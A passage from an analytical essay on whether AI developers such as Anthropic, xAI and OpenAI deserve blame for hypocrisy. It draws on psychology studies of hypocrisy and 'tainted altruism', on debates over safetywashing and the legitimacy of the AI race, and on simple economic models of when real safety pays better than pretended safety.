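The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's critics. Fritz and Miller imagine Olivia, who blames everyone for lying, including herself, but never blames Paige, whom she is infatuated with. They accept that Olivia loses her standing to blame other liars. Someone who condemns Anthropic for a release but does not blame a favourite company for an identical one is in Olivia's position, unless the cases really differ. A broken promise could be such a difference, but it justifies extra blame only for breaking the promise and does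 not excuse the other company's release.

Losing the standing to blame does not make a criticism false. The philosopher Macalester Bell objects to the idea of standing partly because people can learn from the morally corrupt as well as from the pure. Fritz and Miller reply that whether blame is useful is separate from whether someone has the right to blame. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, accepts that hypocritical blame may be better than silence, but still thinks it wrong because the blamer could do better. A regulator should therefore investigate a well-founded complaint about xAI even if it comes from a company with the same fault. A developer's loss of standing is a reason to discount its moralizing, but it does not make the developer's own releases any worse.

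### What silence avoids

By publishing nothing, the silent company avoids breaking an assurance or deceiving people with a false one. If it also refrains from criticising others, it can't lose its standing through hypocrisy. These advantages all concern what it says, and none of them reduces its blame for endangering people.

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar ranked cruelty as the worst of the vices and distrusted the habit of giving hypocrisy that place. Someone who hates hypocrisy above all may end up respecting an openly brutal person for being honest about it. A careless release is not cruelty in the strict sense, since nobody wants the victims to suffer, but Shklar's reasoning still applies, because what happens to the people in danger matters more than whether the company was sincere. That is a good reason to think worse of a frankly reckless company than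 of a hypocritical one whose safeguards are patchy but real. It does not settle the case of the two companies, because they created the same danger and hypocrisy can still make one company's conduct worse than the other's.

Silence can also be deceptive. A company that sells its model to hospitals, knowing they assume somebody has checked it for serious dangers, may mislead them without publishing anything. If the silent company tested its model, found that it could help someone make a pathogen and told nobody, it also failed to warn people who could have prepared. The company with the policy had at least told the public that such models could be dangerous. If it also published its test results before release, while the silent company concealed its own, the silent company may well deserve more blame.

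## Why do people judge hypocrites so harshly, and should they?

Psychologists have found that people judge hypocrites more harshly than others who do the same wrong, and have tested what removes the extra blame. Their main explanation, which inspired Jeffers and Schaefer's hiring game, is that hypocrites falsely signal their own virtue. Blaming them for this is largely justified. But people also tend to think worse of someone who does good for gain than of someone who does no good at all, which is a poor way to judge an AI company.

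### Condemning others as a way of looking good

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) reported five online studies in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* In the first, 619 participants read about characters such as a student in a conversation about exam cheating. They thought better of a student who condemned cheating, but only if they knew nothing about the student's own behaviour. The second study found that condemning a wrong improved a person's reputation more than claiming not to commit it.

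An AI developer that calls its rivals reckless might likewise earn more trust than one that calls itself careful, even though the critic has promised nothing that anyone could check.

The third study had 451 participants. In one scenario, Becky and a friend discuss someone who downloads music illegally, and Becky later does the same. Participants gave her an average rating of about 45 if she had said nothing, 36 if she had falsely said that she never did it, and 32 if she had condemned it. The gap between silence and lying was moderate (d = 0.57, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers), and the gap between lying and hypocrisy was small (d = 0.26). A later replication with 338 participants found a similar gap between silence and lying but almost none between lying and hypocrisy (d = 0.08), though it had too few participants to detect a small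 effect reliably. Both studies found that people judge hypocrites more harshly than those who do wrong and say nothing, but it remains doubtful that people judge hypocrites more harshly than liars.

The fourth study is the most important for AI companies. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Jordan, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, took this to mean that false signalling explains all of our dislike for hypocrites. In the fifth study, participants did not forgive hypocrites who admitted to a different, equally serious wrong, so an admission apparently helps only if it corrects the false impression.

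### Hypocrisy that fools nobody

Jordan's conclusion is probably too strong. In *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) ran seven experiments with 3,468 participants of 64 nationalities and found that people can see hypocrisy even when nobody has pretended to be virtuous. Participants read about a man who worked in an industry such as tobacco and secretly gave money to charity. They thought him more hypocritical if he gave to an anti-smoking cause than to an anti-obesity one, and those who saw more hypocrisy praised the gift less.

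The man was not trying to look good, since he gave anonymously and everyone could see how he earned his living. Participants thought he was trying to ease his conscience, and they saw him as hypocritical when it worked. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that people object to any undeserved moral benefit, including feeling more virtuous than one should.

On this account, a developer that builds technology it calls dangerous and also pays for research to make it safe can look hypocritical without hiding anything or breaking a promise. But this is a weak reason to blame it. The tobacco worker's gift to the anti-smoking cause went towards repairing the kind of harm he helped cause, and smokers would hardly be better off if he had given to the other charity. Safety research is also useful to the public, even if it eases the consciences of the people who pay for it. The suspicion of hypocrisy would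 be fair if the research let executives continue with something they would otherwise have stopped, but outsiders can rarely know that.

### How people judge companies

The order of events also affects how hypocritical someone seems. O'Connor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people mind less when the bad conduct comes before the professed standards, because they think the person has reformed. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied companies' statements about social responsibility and found that participants saw more hypocrisy when a company announced its standards before the conflicting conduct than when it announced them afterwards, though the inconsistency hurt the company either way. Changing how abstract the statement was could also reduce the impression of hypocrisy.

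This works against companies that make commitments early. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, so people will see most of its lapses as contradicting what it had already promised. xAI published its full framework in August 2025, so people can treat whatever it did before then as its old ways. That is partly reasonable, because nobody could have relied on the framework's rules before xAI published them. But early promises are the most useful to the public, and a critic who counts only departures from published frameworks will overlook the nearly two years when Anthropic had a framework and xAI had not finished one.

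Later research on companies separates dishonesty from inconsistency. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, describe how a company can come to look hypocritical either through deceptive practices or through inconsistent behaviour alone. Hang and Chen (2019), in *Corporate social responsibility and hypocrisy*, argue that only inconsistency in bad faith is really hypocrisy. If they are right, people who infer a lie from inconsistency are often reacting to something less serious.

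Dong and colleagues (2021) also found that competent people provoke more outrage for their hypocrisy, even when their competence has nothing to do with the wrong. A company full of celebrated researchers may therefore struggle to convince people that it missed a deadline by accident. None of these experiments involved an AI company, and most of the wrongs in them were far smaller than releasing a dangerous model, so they show the likely direction of people's reactions but not their strength.

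### Doing good for gain

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) examined how people judge those who do good for personal benefit. In the first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those told she worked at a homeless shelter thought him less moral than those told she worked at a coffee shop. In another experiment, with 145 adults, a shop owner who wanted good publicity either gave millions to charity or spent millions on advertising. Participants rated him lower when he gave to charity, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

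In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated the shop owner experiment with 501 Americans, using a plan they had registered in advance, and found a large effect (d = 0.84). *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) found the effect again with new scenarios, in six experiments with 4,732 participants. The table gives average ratings out of 9 from these studies. The last column shows how changing one detail affected the rating of the good deed.

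| Scenario | Good deed for gain | No good deed | Good deed for gain, with one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer wants a date (2014) | 4.75 | 5.62 | not tested |
| The same volunteer (2026) | 4.63 | 5.33 | 5.07, if he admits his motive to her |
| Shop owner wants publicity (2014) | 5.70 | 6.34 | 6.53, with a reminder that he could have bought advertising |
| The same shop owner (2022) | 5.28 | 6.76 | 6.56, with the same reminder |
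| Resort owner wants tourists (2026) | 6.53 | 7.15 | 6.98, if he does not advertise his beach clean-up |
| Drug company owner wants loans (2026) | 6.32 | 7.45 | 7.99, if she also tells investors about her profits |

The effect can cost good causes money. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to choose a fundraiser for either a charity or a corporation. One candidate raised more but took a percentage, and the other charged a small flat fee. On average, people choosing for the charity were willing to give up about $173,000 in extra funds to avoid the profit-making fundraiser, while those choosing for the corporation would give up about $59,000. They may have been thinking of someone like Dan Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years. The company collapsed after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, and he reported that donations from one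 annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

For a real company, the effect was weaker. Newman and Cain asked 206 people to rate the clothing company Gap, and told some of them that it gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Those who were also told that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than those who had heard nothing about the scheme (5.16 against 5.74). But they thought it about equally moral (5.93 against 5.86), so Gap got no moral credit for its donations.

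### Is the reaction a bias?

Newman and Cain attribute the effect to the comparisons people make. People who read about a man donating for publicity compare him with a selfless donor, and he falls short, but people who read about a man buying advertisements don't think of charity at all. When participants saw both volunteers together, they judged the two men about equally moral and the work at the shelter more beneficial. When Alcala and colleagues reminded people that the advertiser could have donated the money, his rating fell from 6.76 to 5.58. Because the judgment changes this much when people see the alternative, it looks like a bias.

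Hafenbrädl disagrees. He argues that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who make real sacrifices, because these rewards would lose their value if anyone could get them with little sacrifice. Someone who does good for gain and lets others think it was selfless is claiming a reward without making the sacrifice. If he is right, people should stop minding once the person is open about the gain, as they did with the volunteer and the drug company owner.

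He also tested this with money. In one experiment, 1,522 people each had 30 cents and decided how much to send to a stranger, who would receive triple that amount and choose how much to return. Some strangers had donated a bonus to charity only after the researchers offered them a larger one for doing so, and senders knew this. When such a stranger merely announced the donation, they sent on average 5.6 cents less than they would have without any information, but the gap was only 2.6 cents when the stranger also admitted to being paid. Strangers who had donated nothing lost trust by admitting it, so openness helped only those who might otherwise have seemed to claim credit.

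This is good evidence that people are partly guarding against deception, but their judgments are still biased. The drug company owner in Hafenbrädl's experiment planned to save thousands of lives a year by giving her drug free to poor people. If she told investors about this but not about her profits, participants thought her less moral than an otherwise identical owner who planned to save nobody. Hiding the profits may justify withholding praise, but not preferring the owner whose plan leaves those people to die. Reminding participants that she could have left out the free drugs raised her rating from 6.32 to 7.19, although her conduct was the same.

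It is easy to judge a safety-branded developer in the same way. People hear that Anthropic cares about safety and that this helps its sales, and they compare it with an imaginary company that cares about safety and wants nothing in return. They may compare Mistral only with other software companies. A fairer critic would compare what all the real companies do about dangerous models, then count any deception separately. By that test, a company is at fault for earning money from a safety claim only if the claim is false, and the blame should grow with what the company gained and how far the claim was from the truth.

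Distrusting hypocrites may also help people predict how others will behave. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) reports that people who blame others for what they do themselves tend to be less motivated to help others. However, this is a correlation among individuals, and the people who write a company's policy may not be the ones who later ignore it.

### What a developer gains by admitting a failure

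Jordan's work on honest hypocrites suggests that a developer that misses its own standard should say so and keep the standard. The admission has to concern the rule it broke. xAI published its coding model's dishonesty rate without mentioning its own limit. One more sentence admitting that the rate exceeded that limit would have corrected the impression that xAI was keeping its rules.

The admission must also come early. The honest hypocrites admitted their lapses when they condemned the behaviour, before anyone had caught them. A company that confesses only after a journalist finds the breach has already received credit for its commitment. Based on these studies, it has little reason to expect the same forgiveness.

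Openly softening a standard can bring harsher judgment than professing an absolute one and breaking it. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants, comparing people who said it was never okay to lie with people who said it was sometimes okay. Both then told equivalent lies. Participants judged the flexible speakers more harshly, even though those speakers had been honest about their views, with differences from d = 0.34 to d = 0.71 in the five experiments that tested this. They took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, even after watching the speaker lie. Few participants themselves believed that lying is never okay.

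Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy resembles the flexible answer, because the company said it could not commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. The results of Huppert and colleagues suggest that many people would have thought better of Anthropic if it had kept the pause commitment and broken it later. They would be right to infer from the new wording that Anthropic is more likely to go ahead with a risky model than the old policy implied. But it would be a mistake to trust a company more for making a promise it has already shown it will not keep.

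Even a full admission removes only the extra blame for hypocrisy. Participants still thought as badly of honest hypocrites for the act itself as they did of people who did the same and said nothing. A developer that releases a dangerous model and admits breaking its policy should therefore expect as much blame for the danger as a developer that never had a policy. It still owes something to the people who relied on the promise, and an admission is most useful to them while they can still turn down the job or revive the bill.

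## Does a safety reputation make the whole AI race more acceptable?

Some critics would oppose a developer more strongly than they oppose its careless rivals, even if it kept every promise, admitted every mistake early and claimed no credit it had not earned. They think a company with a good name makes building dangerous AI look respectable, which helps everyone who is building it. A company cannot answer this legitimacy argument by showing that it kept its word, because the argument does not depend on broken promises or hypocrisy.

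Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause on all frontier AI, makes the argument most bluntly in *Anthropic delenda est*, whose title adapts Cato's demand that Rome destroy Carthage. When people ask why she attacks Anthropic even though other AI companies are worse, Elmore answers that it does the same harm as the others, by trying to build AI far more capable than people, and also "its own unique harm". She argues that many people hesitate to oppose an industry unless all of it is bad, so a single "good guy" protects the rest and makes it harder to pass laws. Elmore also thinks that sparing Anthropic would be poor strategy, because if campaigners brought down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic would win the race.

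Elmore accuses Anthropic of safetywashing, which means using safety language or research to look more responsible than one's conduct warrants. A company that publishes safety principles but tests nothing is safetywashing. The charge overlaps with the legitimacy argument but, unlike it, requires a gap between reputation and conduct. Elmore thinks Anthropic has such a gap and cites the scaling commitments the company dropped. Closing the gap would end the safetywashing, but a company with excellent safeguards might make the race look even more acceptable. Elmore would therefore still object if Anthropic kept its promises.

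Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the AI Safety Camp programme, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of Anthropic's founders. Before leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020, Amodei and several other future Anthropic founders published a paper on how language models improve as developers add data and computing power. Ellen thinks this work showed competitors where to invest.

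Ellen lists the group's three reasons for going ahead: someone else would soon have done the same, they could make the models safe if they got there first, and using the available chips early would prevent a more sudden jump later. Ellen rejects all three, and also objects to their effect on people worried about AI. These people would have recognised the same work as reckless if engineers with no interest in safety had done it, but they hesitated because trusted colleagues were doing it, and some invested or recommended jobs there.

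Ellen uses Liron Shapira's term "tractability-washing" for the subtler fault of promoting safety research in a way that suggests it will catch up with the danger the same people are creating. Even when the research is honest and good, this promotion leads the public to underestimate how much remains unsolved.

### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic assumes that others will build powerful AI whatever it does. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it argued that some serious problems may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models. Amodei has said that a company has to compete, and in some cases lead, while still doing things safely, and that if it does, its "gravitational pull" on the rest of the industry is very great. A rival can hardly claim that it can't afford a safeguard that a successful competitor already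 uses. A company that tests the most capable models can also warn governments about dangers they would otherwise discover late.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 told Ellen that many of the factual claims were wrong, and that they would have quit and spoken out years ago if they shared Ellen's view. The employee relied partly on information they could not publish, so this is hard to weigh. Outsiders can assess another reader's argument that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to help build it, the main effect is that the people who do build it worry less, while progress slows only slightly.

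Both sides could accept that Anthropic restrains the race in some ways and encourages it in others, but they disagree about which effect is larger. Critics describe four ways a safety reputation might do harm, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### Reassuring the public and legislators

Economists and political scientists have studied how voluntary measures affect the demand for law, mostly using pollution. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model it as a game. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a law. Then the companies produce and sell. In simplified form, consumers stay out of politics if

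U(V) ≥ U(V + L) − m − f

where V is the voluntary cut, L is what a law would add, U is how well off a consumer is at that level of pollution control, m is what the consumer would spend on lobbying, and f is the consumer's share of the cost of organising.

Suppose the voluntary cut is worth 7 to each consumer, adding a law would raise this to 10, and campaigning for the law would cost each consumer 4. Campaigning would leave them with 6, so they don't campaign. If the companies had done nothing, consumers might have campaigned and won a law worth 9, leaving them with 5 after costs. The voluntary cut protects consumers less than that law would have, but they are better off because they avoided the cost of campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues show that this can hold generally under certain conditions, so forestalling a law is not always bad for the public.

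Those conditions fit AI poorly. The model assumes that voluntary measures are binding, as when a company builds cleaner equipment into its factory. A safety framework is much easier to undo, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pause commitment. The model also assumes that consumers can observe the measures, but outsiders mostly cannot check how well a developer protects its model weights. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, another economic model, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays, which would matter more in an industry that releases stronger AI models every few months.

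The data in the 1998 working version of the pollution study are also evidence that the threat of regulation makes companies behave better, but they do not show that better behaviour prevented a law, which is the claim critics of AI companies need. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them. Releases were lower in states where the researchers estimated that more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

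In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested that second step directly. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much regulation each group then wanted. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules. Even activists responded this way, which is good evidence for Elmore's mechanism.

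However, the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, reported the effect only when nearly all of them joined. These experiments therefore give the legitimacy argument least support when there is one careful company among careless ones. But the others can copy the careful company. If Anthropic's framework led to the Seoul pledge, and the pledge led to something like an industry standard, then Anthropic's success in spreading good practice would have created the conditions in which voluntary measures displace law.

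The White House accord of September 2026 looks like such a case. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On the same day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Duball concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation.

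The accord is a poor explanation for the lack of a law because the obstacles to one predate it. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as opposed to regulation. On the morning of the accord, before its announcement, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on a bill were making no progress. The accord may still have given politicians a better excuse for inaction. Two days after it, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill. But the accord's text allowed that it "may make sense to codify" its steps later. Meta and xAI also signed it, so Trump was hardly relying on Anthropic's reputation alone.

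Other politicians have treated the companies' own words as a reason to legislate more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of "the very people building this technology" while promising a bill to pause it. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that within a week senators were discussing whether to make developers prove they were taking reasonable precautions. Senator Raphael Warnock (2026) wrote that the companies could not be relied on to regulate themselves.

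This continued after the accord. A week later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). In November, leading Democrats demanded restrictions after reports of safety alarms inside the companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Coxon's warning probably carried more weight because it came from inside a company known for caution. A developer that hires worried people and talks openly about catastrophe may alarm legislators more than it reassures them.

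*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, offers some support for this. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, but trust in technology companies made no significant difference to whether people wanted it. If that is right, Anthropic's warnings could increase support for regulation, while its good reputation might do little to reduce it. But the survey measured trust in technology companies generally, and a correlation cannot show what people would think if Anthropic did not exist.

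Voluntary frameworks can also become law, as they did in California, but critics worry that legislators who start from a company's text will consider only rules that companies are already comfortable with. Ellen criticises Paul Christiano for encouraging safety advocates to support scaling policies, but he accepted part of this worry and wrote that voluntary policies were not "a substitute for regulation".

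### Drawing in staff and money

Elmore says that Anthropic gave idealistic young people who wanted careers in AI safety permission to do work that simply makes AI more capable, by telling them that building advanced models was the only way to work on safety. Ellen makes a similar complaint about 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends jobs at Anthropic. Ellen later acknowledged that it lists mainly safety-related roles, but says Anthropic can move people to other work once they arrive.

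Drake Thomas acknowledged that Anthropic's scaling policy helped it recruit, but it is much less clear where the recruits would otherwise have gone. Some might have worked for campaign groups or governments. Others might have joined OpenAI, and for them Anthropic was a more careful employer. Jan Leike, for instance, left OpenAI and continued his safety research at Anthropic. A careful competitor makes it easier for people like Leike to leave a company they distrust.

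Safety-minded staff may also push their employers from the inside. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at the leading companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It would be odd to count these people only as a loss to safety. But they kept building the technology while they waited for an answer, which is what Elmore objects to.

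Ellen thinks investors who cared about safety were wrong to back Anthropic at the start. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, replied that the founders could easily have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that they seemed to prefer investors whose main aim wasn't profit. Tallinn accepted that having such investors might have helped with recruiting. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who declined a chance to invest, said a main reason was to avoid signaling approval. These positions are compatible, because Tallinn's public backing could have helped Anthropic even if the money made little difference.

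Tallinn's reply also defends him as an investor better than it defends Anthropic. Even if Anthropic would have existed without him, that has no bearing on whether the world would be safer without Anthropic.

### Excuses for rivals

Elmore argues that other developers have adopted Anthropic's excuses. The main one is that if the good people don't build superintelligence, bad people will. Few executives think they are the bad people, so any developer can use this argument to justify any release. It also leaves out what the company could do to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

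Something similar happened in the American chemical industry, which adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care. Maxwell and colleagues cite a claim that Union Carbide used the code to justify refusing stricter environmental practices. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary owned the plant at Bhopal where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. A code that better-behaved companies take seriously can therefore protect a company with a terrible record from pressure to improve.

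AI companies' reasoning has converged. Anthropic says that if it paused alone, this would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). By July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among American developers that none could risk stopping alone. OpenAI's exception for rivals also came six months after Anthropic widened its own. This fits Elmore's account, but companies under the same commercial pressure would probably make the same excuse without copying it. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) raises the same objection to Anthropic's claim that it led its rivals to adopt safety frameworks, since pressure from regulators could also explain why they did. Critics who accept Dubach's point should be equally careful about blaming Anthropic for its rivals' excuses.

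The safety excuse for racing is also older than Anthropic. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop advanced AI safely. Politicians don't need Anthropic to justify a race either. When Trump refused to limit AI in September 2026, he cited economic growth and the American lead over China.

Elmore says she heard that Anthropic could not agree to a conditional pause because it would be "anti-competitive", and she treats this as absurd. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing to such a pause. Anthropic could still ask Congress for an exemption, and how hard it tries to get one would be a fairer test of its sincerity.

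### One more strong competitor

Anthropic might also speed up the race by competing well, whatever people think of its values. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. If each company releases models sooner because the other is close behind, removing one might slow the other down.

Ellen's evidence for this is mostly historical. After GPT-3 appeared, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, failed to persuade executives to invest much more in language models, and Google reacted with urgency only after ChatGPT. Ellen infers that the race was not inevitable and guesses that OpenAI brought it forward by at least a few years. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that somebody else would have started the race straight away. But it mainly concerns what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI, before they founded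 a safety-branded company, and OpenAI released ChatGPT after they had left.

Ellen concedes that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI in releasing models, but adds that less reckless is still reckless. Other critics hold similar views. In an online discussion, a participant asked people to score AI companies by their effect on the future per dollar spent, with −100 for the worst. One critic guessed −100 for an average company and −75 for Anthropic, reasoning that Anthropic made things worse by adding competition but that a superintelligence under its control was slightly less likely to kill everyone. The critic also saw a substantial chance, though below 50 per cent, that Anthropic was the most harmful company, because its partial concern for safety might create a false sense of security that kept good laws from passing. Another critic thought Anthropic was doing more damage than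 OpenAI, but put the uncertainty at several orders of magnitude.

These numbers are guesses, but they show how much depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that −75 covers only the direct harm of a dollar Anthropic spends, and that each such dollar replaces *r* dollars that average rivals would have spent. Its net effect is then

−75 + 100*r*

If Anthropic's spending displaces no rival spending, its effect is −75. If it displaces rival spending dollar for dollar, the effect is +25, and even someone who thinks the company is harmful should be glad it exists. The break-even point is *r* = 0.75, where each dollar Anthropic spends displaces 75 cents of rival spending, but nobody knows the true value of *r*. A large company can also do more total harm than a smaller one that does more harm per dollar. On these scores, Anthropic would do as much damage as an average rival once it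 spent a third more than that rival.

### What would settle the question

None of the four effects has been measured well. The best evidence is that voluntary measures can weaken support for law, but it comes from environmental policy and is strongest for whole industries. The case for the other effects depends on history and guesses about motives. This evidence justifies scrutiny of Anthropic's political influence and is a good reason for legislators not to accept any company's framework as a substitute for a law. It is too weak to show that Anthropic does more harm than xAI or OpenAI.

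Each effect calls for a different comparison:

| Possible harm | What would need comparing | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring voters and legislators | Their support for a law with and without a careful company in view | Experiments that describe one careful developer, an industry-wide pledge or neither; records of private meetings with officials |
| Drawing in staff and money | What recruits and investors did, and what they would have done instead | Competing job offers, and moves from safety research to other work |
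| Excusing rivals | Rivals' decisions before and after they began to use Anthropic's reasoning | Internal memos, for example from lawsuits |
| Adding a competitor | Rivals' spending and release dates with and without pressure from Anthropic | Planned and actual release dates around each major Claude launch |

The experiment on voters would be the cheapest to run, and would test Elmore's claim that one good company shields the bad ones. If people told only about Anthropic wanted regulation as much as people told nothing, that would be evidence against the claim. The researchers should show some participants Anthropic's warnings as well as its safeguards, because the company publishes both and they may move opinion in opposite directions.

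Anthropic could supply the staff data. It knows how many of the people it hired for safety research now work on making its models more capable, and it could ask new recruits which other jobs they turned down.

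## How is a race to the top supposed to work?

Whether Anthropic slows the AI race or speeds it up depends largely on whether its conduct changes what its rivals do. Its strategy for changing their behavior, which it calls the race to the top, is to compete on safety so successfully that rivals feel obliged to match it. The phrase reverses the familiar "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safeguards to keep up with one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

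In a second essay that November, Amodei described three ways this could reduce risk across the industry. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can use. It adopts responsible practices that attract the best staff, which encourages other companies to do the same. It publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry. Only the second is really a race, because a published method can help even if no customer or recruit cares about safety. In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said Anthropic had spent about four years studying the inner workings of its models when the work had no commercial value, and had published all of it (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

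The competitive part works mainly through recruiting. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media, and compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. It is plausible that companies respond this way to losing good candidates, but Amodei calls the practice "X" and gives no example, so outsiders cannot check his account.

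### What the strategy assumes

Suppose a developer lets outside testers examine every new model before release, which delays each launch by a month. To start a race to the top, it first has to survive the delays. Customers, recruits or journalists have to notice the testing and prefer the company because of it. Rivals have to realise why they are losing people or sales, and decide that copying the practice would hurt them less. They then have to give testers real access, rather than publish a page about their commitment to testing and carry on as before.

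Anthropic's first costly decision of this kind did not set off a race to the top. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because Amodei did not want to trigger a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It impressed people who already worried about AI safety, but customers had never heard of the product, so they could hardly reward Anthropic for withholding it.

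Amodei compared that decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. He told Perrigo he wanted to change the industry so that "everyone's incentivized to do the right thing". The race to the top would do this by making the careful choice the profitable one. Jack Clark described the bet as "a safer technology makes more money". Anthropic has listed the race to the top among its company values, adding that "the market agrees" (Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*).

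The strategy also gives Anthropic a reason to build stronger models. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but also that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to manage this tension. A critic can accept that and still worry that a company that believes its influence depends on its lead can justify almost any release as good for safety.

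### Telling real safety from its appearance

The weakest assumption is that the rewards go to companies that are actually safe. The economist George Akerlof explained the difficulty in his 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and worth £10,000 to a buyer, half are bad and worth £4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer choosing blindly would pay about £7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than £8,000, they withdraw them, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to £4,000. No good cars are sold, although buyers would have paid up to £10,000 for a car they knew was good.

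A hospital buying an AI system is in a similar position. It can check whether the system summarises patients' notes correctly, but it cannot check whether spies could steal the model's weights or whether the developer tested thoroughly for help with biological weapons. If a convincing safety page is enough to win the contract, a developer that also pays for the safeguards spends more without gaining any advantage.

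A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates when honesty pays. Let *b* be the value of a safety reputation to a developer, and *c* the cost of the safeguards that would justify it. A developer that only pretends to be safe saves *c*, but outsiders expose it with probability *p*, and it then loses *L* in customers, staff and penalties. On average the two strategies pay:

- Real safety: *b* − *c*
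- Pretence: *b* − *pL*

Real safety pays better than faking it only if the expected loss from exposure, *pL*, is greater than the cost of real safety, *c*. With *b* = 20, *c* = 10 and *L* = 40, real safety always pays *b* − *c* = 10, and faking it pays less than that only if the chance of exposure, *p*, is above 25 per cent.

| Chance of exposure | Real safety pays | Pretence pays |
|---|---|---|
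| 10% | 10 | 16 |
| 25% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 60% | 10 | −4 |

The value of the reputation, *b*, drops out of the comparison. If customers start to care twice as much about safety, pretending to be safe becomes more attractive by exactly as much as being safe does. Their concern encourages companies to make safety claims they otherwise wouldn't have made, but it can't make those claims true.

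Honest developers gain when others are punished for pretending, as in Jeffers and Schaefer's hiring game. A race to the top needs both closer scrutiny, which raises *p*, and heavier sanctions for false claims, which raise *L*.

Critics also have to be accurate. If they wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability *q*, and customers believe them, the developer earns only *b* − *c* − *qL*. If *q* is 10 per cent, the chance of exposing a pretender has to be above 35 per cent for the honest developer to earn more than the pretender.

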